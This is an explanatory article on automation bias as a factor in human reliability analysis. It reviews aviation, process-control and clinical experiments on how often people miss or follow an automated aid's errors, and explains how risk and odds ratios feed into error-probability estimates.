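# Automation bias as a factor in human reliability: estimating how often reviewers miss a machine's errors

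## What is automation bias, and why would a risk analyst want a number for it?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. An aid is any automated system that flags, diagnoses or recommends while a person decides, such as a cockpit warning display, software that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray, or an AI model that drafts a decision for an official to sign. The person who decides is often also the reviewer, who is supposed to catch the aid's errors. Automation bias makes reviewers catch fewer of these errors than their skill alone would suggest.

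The term "automation bias" dates from aviation research in the mid-1990s. Airlines had automated much of the flight deck to reduce human error, but Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, suspected that automation was also creating a new kind of error. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) still called the bias "possible". The definition that lasted comes from *Automation bias*, an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues with airline pilots in simulated flight. It applies the term to the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It helps to distinguish the tendency from the errors, because a reviewer can rely on an aid for years without making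 an error, as long as the aid happens to be right.

### Omission errors, commission errors and complacency

People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice even though available evidence contradicts it. A spell-checker can lead to both. Someone types "form" for "from", sees no red underline and sends the letter (omission). Someone else types "definately" and accepts the checker's suggestion, "defiantly", though the sentence makes no sense with it (commission).

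The same two errors occur where much more is at stake. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver was watching a movie and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver did not step in. Their example of a commission error is the US Army's Patriot missile system. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a conference paper on the use of AI in nuclear safety review, recounts how Patriot operators in the Iraq war of 2003 relied on the system's threat classifications and fired on two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Kahn and colleagues also count the British Post Office scandal as automation bias, although the faulty accounting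 system involved did not use AI. It led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, because the people using the system accepted its figures despite substantial evidence against them and chose to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

People miss problems even without an aid, so not every miss is a case of automation bias. To find the aid's contribution, an experimenter has to compare people with and without it on the same events. Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, did this with students watching simulated flight instruments. Students with an aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for those without one. Commission errors, in which people follow an aid's wrong advice, are harder to measure this way because, as Skitka points out, they are logically possible only when there is an aid. The nearest comparison is with the wrong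 answers that people reach by themselves on the same case.

Complacency, a related idea with a separate history, is reduced monitoring of automation, usually automation that has worked well so far. The term refers to how people monitor rather than to the errors they make. A complacent reviewer of safety documents might stop opening the underlying files because the aid's summaries have always matched them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. The review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. It found both in experts and novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

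That last conclusion is in tension with European law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, lending and policing. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that such a system reach its users in a form that enables overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the text calls automation bias. The provision does not apply yet. It takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in Annex III, according to the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

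This modest duty falls mainly on the companies that provide AI systems. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus does too little to address design and context as causes of the bias, and that a duty of awareness will be hard to enforce. Article 14 sets no limit on how many wrong outputs the overseer may miss, and awareness alone doesn't provide an estimate of that number. The obvious source for one is human reliability analysis, which has been used to quantify human failure for decades.

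### Human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at a task, for use in a risk model. Much of it developed in the nuclear power industry. An engineer who models an accident at a plant can look up how often a pump fails to start. If an operator has to start the pump, the engineer also needs a figure for how often the operator fails. Other industries need such figures too. The Energy Institute's *Estimating human error probabilities in quantitative risk assessment* (2026), a guide for safety professionals, attributes more than half of major incidents to human error.

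The basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for that error. If operators turn the wrong switch 3 times in 1,000 attempts, the HEP is 0.003. Analysts can seldom count errors this way because the situations they worry about are rare. Most methods therefore start with a baseline HEP for a broad type of task and adjust it for the circumstances, as Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra explain in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a report for the US nuclear regulator.

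A condition that raises or lowers an HEP is a performance-shaping factor (PSF), and the number by which it changes the baseline is its multiplier. (The regulator's newer methods say "performance-influencing factor".) Blackman, Gertman and Boring (2008), in *Human Error Quantification Using Performance Shaping Factors in the SPAR-H Method*, describe a simple version. Their baseline is 0.01 for a task that involves diagnosis and 0.001 for one that consists mainly of carrying out an action. High stress has a multiplier of 2, and a procedure that exists but is hard to use has a multiplier of 5. An operator who has to diagnose a fault under high stress with a poor procedure then has an HEP of

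0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.10,

or one failure in ten attempts. Multipliers can also be smaller than 1. Extensive experience has a multiplier of 0.1, which would bring the same operator back to 0.01.

SPAR-H has eight such factors, and reliance on an automated aid is not among them. The closest is ergonomics, which has a multiplier of 50 when instruments are missing or misleading. That multiplier covers an operator who has no correct information, but not a reviewer who has it and doesn't look at it because the aid has already given an answer.

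Automation bias could become a ninth factor, and the way multipliers are defined makes the idea attractive. Xing and colleagues calculate a factor's multiplier, or weight, as the error rate when the factor is present divided by the error rate when it has no effect. Experiments comparing people with and without an aid have measured something very like those two rates.

### The arithmetic of oversight

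Risk analysts have a particular reason to want the number. When an organisation puts a person in charge of checking an aid, harm follows only if two things go wrong together: the aid errs and the reviewer lets the error through. So

rate of uncaught errors = aid's error rate × miss probability,

where the miss probability is the chance that the reviewer fails to correct the aid, given that the aid is wrong. Developers and buyers usually put their effort into measuring the aid's error rate. Stein argues that in nuclear safety review the more important question is a different one: "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" The miss probability is the numerical form of that question.

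Some people in effect set the probability that a reviewer misses a machine's error at zero. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is overseeing it. A more careful analyst will often use the unaided error probability, the chance that a reviewer errs on a case without an aid. This is a natural choice because figures for people working alone are much easier to find.

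Suppose an aid makes 10,000 recommendations, 2% of them wrong, and a reviewer's unaided error probability is 0.10. That probability is plausible for difficult work. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, note that specialists reading breast X-rays may fail to recall well over 10% of patients who have cancer. The aid makes 200 errors. If it has no influence on the reviewer, the reviewer catches 180 and misses 20, which is 0.2% of all recommendations.

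If the aid does influence the reviewer, 20 is too low. Suppose the reviewer checks less thoroughly when a recommendation is already on the screen, and the miss probability rises to 0.30. Then 60 errors get through. The aid's own error rate is unchanged, so an analyst who had tested only the aid would have reported a third of the true rate.

Strigini and colleagues, who study the dependability of computer systems, doubt two convenient assumptions behind the shortcut: that the reader's performance can be estimated from the abundant data on people working without the aid, and that human and machine failures are independent. The aid may change how the person reads the X-ray, for instance through automation bias. And the cases the software gets wrong may also be hard for people. If the reviewer in the example would have erred on a quarter of those 200 cases even when working alone, 50 errors get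 through without any automation bias. An analyst who compared 50 with 20 and attributed the difference to the aid's influence would be wrong. A fair comparison needs the unaided error probability on the same cases where the aid fails.

Adding a second reviewer has the same difficulty. Article 14 requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on the result of a remote biometric identification system, such as live face recognition. Some police and border uses are exempt. If each reviewer had a miss probability of 0.10 and they failed independently, both would miss only 2 of the 200 errors. But they are checking the same output, so whatever misled the first may well mislead the second.

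None of this means that the reviewer would do better without the aid. Strigini and colleagues write the total probability of human failure as a sum of two parts, one for the cases where the machine fails and one for the cases where it succeeds:

P(human fails) = P(human fails, given machine fails) × P(machine fails) + P(human fails, given machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds).

A reviewer working alone on all 10,000 cases would make 1,000 errors. If the miss probability with the aid is 0.30, and the reviewer errs on only 1% of the 9,800 cases where the aid is right, the reviewer would make 60 errors where the aid is wrong and 98 where it is right, or 158 in total. The aid would prevent more than 800 errors but make the reviewer three times as likely to err on the 200 cases where it is wrong. Skitka's students showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, since those with the aid responded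 correctly to more of the 100 events overall. To judge whether the trade is a good one, the analyst needs to know how many errors to expect where the aid is wrong and how much harm they would do.

### Risk ratios and odds ratios

"Three times as likely" is a risk ratio, which is one error probability divided by another (here 0.30 / 0.10 = 3). It works exactly as a multiplier does in HRA. Many studies instead report an odds ratio, which is the odds of an error in one condition divided by the odds in another. The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of an error. For the reviewer in the example, the unaided odds are 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11, and the odds at a miss probability of 0.30 are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. The odds ratio is therefore about 3.86, although the risk ratio is 3.

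When errors are rare the difference hardly matters. A rise from 0.001 to 0.003 has a risk ratio of 3 and an odds ratio of 3.006. As errors become common the two move apart:

| Miss probability | Errors that get through, out of 200 | Risk ratio against 0.10 | Odds ratio against 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 0.30 | 60 | 3 | 3.86 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 180 | 9 | 81 |

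With a baseline miss probability of 0.10, the risk ratio cannot exceed 10, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but the odds ratio has no upper limit. An analyst who multiplies the baseline by a published odds ratio of 9 will get a miss probability of 0.90 and predict 180 uncaught errors instead of the correct 100. The same mistake with an odds ratio of 81 gives 8.1, which is easier to notice because no probability can be that high.

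## How often do people miss an aid's errors in simulated flight and process control?

In simulated cockpits and control rooms, people have missed between about a fifth and nearly all of an aid's errors. People who did comparable tasks without the aid failed between 3% and 25% of the time. These ranges come from only a handful of experiments. Most of the experiments used students, and several gave each person only one chance to err.

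### Skitka's students

The 41% and 3% quoted earlier come from the first study in Skitka's report to NASA. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes that study as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's aid.

Eighty undergraduates took part, half of them with the aid. Each flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes. They had to use a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, a task that never paused and took more of their attention than anything else. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. If a student ignored a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds.

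The aid was a message panel in one corner of the screen, which announced these events and told the student what to do. Over 100 events it failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six others. The students knew that this could happen, since Skitka had told them that the aid was not completely reliable and that the gauges and the map always were. Everything they needed to catch the aid's errors was on the same screen. The averages per student were as follows:

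| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events: correct responses | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce: misses | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive: directives followed | 3.92 | no aid to follow |
| All 100 events: correct responses | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students missed 41% of the unannounced events and followed 65% of the wrong directives. They still did better overall because they were right on 94% of the ordinary events, compared with 82% for the unaided students.

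Skitka's discussion of the results misstates the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six, which implies 59%. Students followed the aid's wrong directives 65% of the time, so the two figures may have been confused.

The 3% miss rate for students without the aid is harder to trust than the 41%. Skitka scored an unannounced event as missed only if the student pressed nothing, because even a wrong button showed that the student had noticed something. On the ordinary events she counted correct responses, and the same students failed 18% of the time. Part of that gap presumably comes from the more lenient scoring of unannounced events. The 3% also rests on very few errors, since an average of 0.18 misses across 40 students is about seven in total. With half or twice as many, the aid would still clearly have made people less watchful,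 but any ratio that divides by the 3% would double or halve.

Skitka gives no unaided rate for the wrong directives, but we can estimate one from her totals. Subtracting the ordinary and the unannounced events from the unaided students' 83.68 correct responses leaves about six, for six events, so they made almost no errors where the aid misled the other students. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Skitka's example of a wrong directive is a message that a gauge is in the red zone when it isn't, and a student without an aid handles that correctly by doing nothing.

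Individuals also differed widely from the average. Of the 39 aided students in Skitka's breakdown, one followed none of the six wrong directives, nine followed five, and nine followed all six. If every student had had the same 65% chance of following each directive, only about three would have followed all six. A miss probability of 0.65 therefore describes the group much better than it describes any one reviewer, and an organisation with only one or two reviewers could see a very different rate.

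Skitka's second study had no unaided group, but it shows how closely the earlier error rates were replicated. The 144 students worked with the aid, alone or in pairs, and again faced six unannounced events and six wrong directives. They missed 31% of the events and followed 54% of the wrong directives. Much of the drop in commission errors came from training. Students with the usual instructions followed 64% of the wrong directives, almost exactly the earlier rate, while those taught about omission and commission errors followed 43%. The training did not reduce omission errors. Neither kind of error fell significantly when students were told they must verify every directive, worked with a second crew member, or saw the word "Verify" on each message.

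### Airline pilots

Studies of pilots give little evidence that professional habits make them much better than students at catching an aid's errors, although these studies are poorer sources of numerical estimates.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, used a simulated engine shutdown to compare crews who had a traditional paper checklist with crews who had one of two electronic versions. They concluded that some checklists encourage crews to rely on the checklist's indication of the aircraft's state instead of looking at the system itself, which discourages them from gathering information and may lead to dangerous errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the often-repeated figures from this simulation. When the automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, 75% of the pilots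 complied, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same error.

Aviation Today reports the same percentages but says only that the crews shut down "an engine". Shutting down the healthy engine while the other one burns is plainly an error, but shutting down an engine on a doubtful warning might be a defensible precaution. Neither account gives the number of crews. With eight in each group, for example, 75% against 25% would mean six crews against two, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eight.

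Even with only a paper checklist, 25% of the pilots went wrong, so the situation itself must have been confusing. An analyst who compared the 75% with a general figure for pilot error, rather than with this 25%, would attribute too much of the error to the electronic checklist.

Skitka and Mosier's group later ran trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the alerting display showed a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other fire indicators they could check. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of them shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

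Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recalls that pilots in the group's simulations "remembered" several indicators that confirmed the fire and used them to justify the shutdown, although those indicators had not been present. An estimate of the miss probability based on what these pilots said they would do, or said they had done, would have been far too low.

The phantom indicators appeared in, among others, Mosier, Skitka and Heers's 1998 experiment with glass cockpits, which show their instruments on screens. The usual definition of automation bias comes from this experiment. Trying to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect on their performance, though pilots who felt accountable anyway made fewer errors. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than the inexperienced ones. Mosier explains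 that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect to see. This is only one experiment, but it is a reason not to lower the students' rates just because the real reviewers will be experienced.

In a 2007 study that Mosier summarises, pilots who saw contradictory indicators took more time, looked at more information and double-checked more often. When they had to reach a diagnosis quickly, they searched much less thoroughly and their diagnoses were less accurate.

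None of the group's false-fire trials had an unaided comparison. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) included one in a simulator experiment on icing, which Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Ice can form on the wings or on the tailplane, and the pilot has to work out which in order to respond properly. One group had an aid that identified the location of the ice, another had an aid that also recommended what to do, and a baseline group had no aid. Both aids considerably increased the number of correct responses when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than the baseline group, mainly because they followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong recommendations harmed performance more than wrong identifications alone.

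The same reversal appears in neighbouring fields. Rovira and colleagues (2007), whose work Manzey and colleagues also summarise, found it in military-style command and control decisions. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports it for an air traffic control task that involved detecting aircraft on conflicting courses. People with the aid were more accurate than unaided people when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. The direction of the effect is therefore about as well established as anything in this literature, but its size is less certain.

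### Process control

The first of two experiments by Manzey and colleagues is more informative about the size of the effect on commission errors than any of the pilot studies. They simulated a space capsule's life-support system, which normally runs by itself and keeps oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits. Occasionally a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor fails. An alarm then lights up, and the operator has to work out the cause and send the right repair order.

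The participants were 56 engineering students, who attended two sessions of four and a half hours and had to pass a test on the system before the experiment began. They were therefore rather better prepared than Skitka's undergraduates. Fourteen of them diagnosed every fault by hand. The other 42 used one of three versions of an aid. The first gave only a diagnosis, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third also carried out those actions once the operator agreed. To check the diagnosis, an operator had to click on tanks, flow meters and graphs, which each showed a reading for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough for most faults. The experimenters warned the aided students to check the diagnosis before ordering a repair, although the aid had never been wrong during practice.

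The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults over three 40-minute blocks, then misdiagnosed one more. Of the 42 aided students, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students who worked by hand, one (7%) got the same fault wrong.

The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates reasonably compatible with the results, are wide: about 29% to 58% for the aided students and about 1% to 31% for the unaided ones. The unaided students also diagnosed the 18 ordinary faults and got about 9% wrong, which gives a second estimate of the unaided rate. It is close to the 7% and is based on some 250 diagnoses instead of 14. The misdiagnosed fault therefore does not seem to have been unusually hard.

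Students did better overall with the aid, as people did in Skitka's experiment. With its help they diagnosed nearly all the ordinary faults correctly, so over all 19 faults the average aided student made about 0.4 wrong diagnoses, compared with about 1.7 for the average student working by hand.

Two earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues, both from 2008, found widely different rates. They also used a simulated life-support system and a single kind of failure, a wrong diagnosis from the aid. In one study 21% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis, and in the other 75% did. Manzey's 43% falls between the two. Since rates can differ by a factor of more than three for the same type of task and failure, an analyst can't treat any one of them as a constant of human nature, and the risk model should include the spread as well as the average.

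### Checking without noticing

Bahner's participants tended to accept the aid's diagnoses without verifying them properly, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis mostly hadn't checked it. Only a minority of those who had looked at all the necessary information made the error.

Manzey and colleagues logged every click in their simulation, so they could compare the readings each student opened with those needed to confirm or refute the diagnosis. During the aid's 18 correct diagnoses, students using it opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average. Over time they stopped looking at information that was useful but not necessary, while still opening the readings they needed. The average fell slightly as checking took more effort, from 97.6% for the simplest faults to 91.1% for the most complex, which required the operator to intervene in the system as well as read it.

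Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and the other seven had cut the check short. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on the earlier, correct diagnoses, evidently because something didn't fit. Students who missed it spent no longer than before.

Manzey and colleagues suspect that many of the 11 looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in, but these people may instead have understood the contradiction and sided with the aid. The researchers couldn't tell which from the click log, so they designed their second experiment to question people immediately after the decision. The distinction matters morally to Jovchevski and colleagues. They call automation bias "weak" when someone follows an aid without consulting contrary evidence, which they associate with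 negligence, and "strong" when someone follows it despite being aware of that evidence, which they associate with undue deference to the machine. Someone who opens the right screen but fails to register what is on it doesn't fit neatly into either category.

Many organisations could easily record whether a reviewer opened the underlying file, but that record is weak evidence that the review works. In this experiment, 11 of the 18 people who let the error through would have passed such a check. Time spent might be a better sign, but only when compared with the same person's usual pace.

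The evidence conflicts on whether people check less when the aid does more of the job. The rate of commission errors was 43% with the aid that only diagnosed, 50% with the one that also listed actions and 36% with the one that carried them out. With 14 people per group, those differences are too small to show an effect. Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues, found more harm from aids that recommended specific decisions. But Lorenz and colleagues (2002), using essentially the same life-support task, found that people with the most automated aid spent more time on cross-checks, perhaps because that aid gave them a fixed time to veto its plan. I would be wary of adjusting for the degree of automation based on these results.

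### An aid that is wrong and an aid that is gone

People seem to cope much better when an aid breaks down altogether than when it gives bad advice or stays silent. At the end of their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues took the aid away and had everyone diagnose six faults by hand. The students who had been using it were about as accurate as they had been at the start, before they had any aid, when the three groups got between 81% and 86% of faults right. They therefore got roughly one fault in six wrong with the aid gone, compared with more than two in five when the aid was wrong.

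The students had evidently not forgotten how to diagnose a fault. However, those whose aid had carried out the repairs became slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level stable by hand, while the other aided students improved with practice. But operators become alert again when they know an aid has broken down, and not when it gives a wrong diagnosis that looks like the previous 18.

An aid's silent failure is more dangerous than an open breakdown because it looks like normal operation. In Skitka's two studies, silent failure was still less harmful than wrong advice. Her students missed 41% and 31% of the events the aid failed to announce, and followed 65% and 54% of its wrong directives. The comparison is a little unfair, since she scored a miss only if the student did nothing. Even so, it suggests that an analyst should ask how an aid fails as well as how often. At the rates in her first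 study, a reviewer would miss about 46 of 100 errors if 80% were silent failures and 20% were wrong advice, and about 60 if the proportions were reversed.

### The rates side by side

Each rate in the table below is the share of opportunities in which people missed the event or followed the wrong advice. When each person had only one opportunity, the rate is also the share of people who erred.

| Experiment and type of error | Participants | Opportunities per person | Rate with the aid | Rate without it |
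|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, first study: omission | 80 students, half with the aid | 6 | 41% | 3% |
| Skitka, first study: commission | the aided half | 6 | 65% | close to 0%, implied by the totals |
| Skitka, second study: omission | 144 students, alone or in pairs | 6 | 31% | no unaided group |
| Skitka, second study: commission | the same students | 6 | 54% | no unaided group |
| Engine shutdown, Mosier and colleagues: commission | flight crews, number not given in later accounts | 1 | 75% | 25%, with a paper checklist |
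| False fire message, as told by Aviation Today: commission | pilots, number not given | 1 | virtually all | no unaided group |
| Bahner's two studies, as told by Manzey and colleagues: commission | operators of a simulated life-support system | 1 | 21% and 75% | not given |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment: commission | 56 engineering students, 42 with an aid | 1 | 43% | 7% |

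## How much does wrong advice from an aid raise clinicians' error rates?

Clinicians who get wrong advice from an aid make about 26% more wrong decisions than clinicians who have no aid, according to a 2012 meta-analysis. In simulated cockpits and control rooms, error rates often rose several times over. The clinicians in the pooled studies had less room for such an increase because they were already wrong 42% of the time without an aid. In other clinical experiments, the increase ranges from nothing to almost ninefold.

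### Four studies out of 74

The 26% comes from Goddard's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*. Goddard also published the thesis's literature review with Roudsari and Wyatt. The search covered healthcare, aviation and other fields, and found 13,821 papers. Of these, 74 met the criteria, and only four were similar enough to pool.

Three of the four studies used electrocardiograms (ECGs), traces of the heart's electrical activity that often come with a computer's interpretation. Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, gave 40 primary care physicians ten written cases with ECGs, and half of the physicians also received the computer's reports. In Tsai's 2003 study, 30 physicians read ECGs with or without a computer's interpretation. Southern's study, *The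 effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), gave one ECG to 105 residents (doctors in specialist training). Some copies carried a false computer finding of acute ischemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart. In the fourth study, by Sowan, nurses looked for medication errors.

| Study | Wrong decisions with the aid | Wrong decisions without it | Risk ratio |
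|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson and colleagues | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 |
| Southern | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 |

The 95% confidence interval for the pooled risk ratio runs from 1.11 to 1.44. Tsai's physicians were correct 57% of the time without the computer and 48% of the time with its wrong interpretation. A strength of the ECG studies is that the unaided doctors read the same ECGs that the computer had misread, so their error rates already reflect how hard those cases were.

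Two of the four studies fit the pool badly. Southern's study had 105 residents but is listed in the table with 210 decisions, apparently because Goddard counted each resident twice, once for reading the ECG and once for choosing a treatment. The study analyzed the two separately. The false finding had no significant effect on how residents interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended urgent revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who didn't. Averaging the two outcomes hides this risk ratio of about 3. A reviewer can apparently read the evidence much as before and still act on the machine's conclusion.

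Sowan's study may not belong in the pool. In *Impact of computerized orders for pediatric continuous drug infusions*, Sowan, Gaffoor and colleagues (2010) describe comparing computerized with handwritten drug orders, which nurses used to check whether someone had programmed an infusion pump wrongly. The mistake was in the pump, so neither group was following wrong advice from an aid.

Neither problem changes the pooled estimate much. The risk ratio is still 1.26 without Sowan, and about 1.22, with an interval from 1.06 to 1.41, without both Sowan and Southern. That last estimate comes entirely from two studies of doctors reading ECGs, the later of them from 2003.

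The bigger limitation is the high baseline error rate. Hillson's physicians were wrong 70% of the time without the computer, so their risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.43 even if they had all followed every wrong report. Their risk ratio was 1.24, while their odds ratio was 2.9. The four studies' risk ratios differ by no more than chance would produce, but four studies are weak evidence that the effect is stable. All four also had unaided error rates of at least 26%, so they provide no evidence about how wrong advice affects someone who errs once in a hundred cases, which is the sort of baseline HRA often starts from.

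A later ECG experiment found an effect in the same direction. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) reported that a single correct proposal from the computer made interpretations more accurate, while a single incorrect one made them substantially less accurate.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* gives figures from ordinary practice. It covers 988 patients in one Swedish region whom ECG software had diagnosed with one of these two heart rhythm disturbances. The diagnosis was false for 89 of them, and primary care physicians left 36 of these errors (40%) uncorrected. Twelve patients went on to take anticoagulants they didn't need. Another study, summarised in *Black Box Warning*, found that clinicians accepted about a quarter of false computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation.

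These are miss probabilities in the strict sense, and they come from real patients. Without an unaided comparison, an analyst can use them as rates but can't calculate a multiplier from them. The Swedish researchers also had to judge from patient records whether a physician had corrected the software, and a physician may notice an error without recording it.

### Right answers changed to wrong ones

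Some experiments ask clinicians for an answer, then show them the aid's advice and let them change their answer. This separates the aid's influence from the mistakes clinicians would have made alone. Researchers call a switch from a correct answer to a wrong one a "negative consultation". Goddard considers these switches the clearest measure of automation bias.

Four studies in the review reported how often clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after consulting an aid. These "negative consultations" occurred in 6% of cases in Friedman's study, 7% in Westbrook's, 8% in Berner's and 11% in McKibbon's. The benefits were usually larger. Friedman's clinicians gained a correct diagnosis in 12% of cases, twice as many as they lost, and the share of correct answers in Westbrook's study rose from 29% to 50%.

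It would be a mistake to set the 6% to 11% beside the 54% from the meta-analysis and conclude that the problem is smaller than it seemed. The percentages have different denominators. The negative consultation rate counts all cases, including those where the advice was right and those where the clinician's first answer was already wrong. Neither kind gives wrong advice a chance to spoil a right answer. For an aid that recommends an answer, the rate is roughly

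share of cases with wrong advice × share of those with a right first answer × chance of switching.

If an aid is wrong in one case out of a hundred, its wrong advice can cause errors in at most about 1% of cases, even if users accept all its advice.

Goddard's own experiment shows how much the denominator matters. Twenty-six British general practitioners (GPs) each worked through 20 prescribing scenarios. They chose a drug, saw the advice of a simulated aid and could then change their choice. The advice was wrong in 156 of the 520 cases. The GPs changed a right prescription to a wrong one 27 times:

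| Denominator | Cases | The 27 switches as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 520 | 5.2% |
| Cases with wrong advice | 156 | 17.3% |
| Cases with wrong advice and a right first answer | about 79 | about 34% |

The last row is an estimate that assumes the GPs' first answers were right as often in the wrong-advice cases as they were overall (50.4%). On the same assumption, the GPs started with a wrong answer in about 181 of the cases where the advice was right, and they corrected 68 of those answers, or 38%. So when the aid contradicted them, they followed bad advice about as often as good advice. In Goddard's own test, too, the balance of harmful and helpful switches was no better than chance. The GPs still improved from 50.4% to 58.3% correct, because the aid was right more often than they were.

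A risk analyst needs a miss probability that includes GPs who started with a wrong prescription and kept it, because they also failed to prevent the harm. Even the 34% leaves those cases out. With them included, about 67% of prescriptions were wrong after wrong advice, compared with about 50% before it. The risk ratio is then roughly 1.3, close to the figure from the meta-analysis.

Fifteen of the 26 GPs made at least one harmful switch, dropping a right answer for the aid's wrong one. Four GPs said afterwards that they had found the aid unreliable, but two of them had still made a harmful switch. GPs with more years of practice changed their answers less often, though they did not make significantly fewer harmful switches. The response rate was below 5%, so these GPs may not have been typical.

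The same rate can also occur with an aid that does more harm than good. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, wrong AI output overturned 38 correct judgments in 560 (about 7%), while right output corrected only 29 wrong ones. There were 19 harmful switches with time pressure and 19 without, although time pressure seemed to worsen their effect on accuracy.

### False alerts and missing alerts

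Software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested both failures in one experiment. 120 Australian students in the last two years of a medical degree each prescribed for nine simulated patients. They worked from lists of requested medicines, each of which included one that was clearly dangerous for that patient.

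Three of the nine scenarios had no alerts, and the students knew this. In another three, an alert appeared for the dangerous medicine. In the remaining three, the software gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the built-in drug reference, which they could open from the alert.

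| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Leaving out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The risk ratio is 1.6 for omission errors and 8.7 for commission errors, even though both come from the same students, software and patients. Without alerts, students overlooked nearly half of the dangerous medicines, so the omission rate could only about double. They had little reason to leave out a safe medicine without a warning, so the baseline for commission errors was near zero, as it was for wrong directives among Skitka's students. An analyst who applied either ratio to all prescribing errors would badly misjudge the other kind.

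The 28.7% increase in omission errors that Lyell and colleagues report is in percentage points, from 49.1% to 77.8%. The relative increase is 58%, so an analyst who used 1.287 as the multiplier would understate that increase by about half.

The alerts were still useful on balance. At these rates, students would miss fewer dangerous medicines with the software than without it, as long as the share it failed to flag was below 59%. That threshold is only a rough guide, because people would probably stop relying on software that failed so often.

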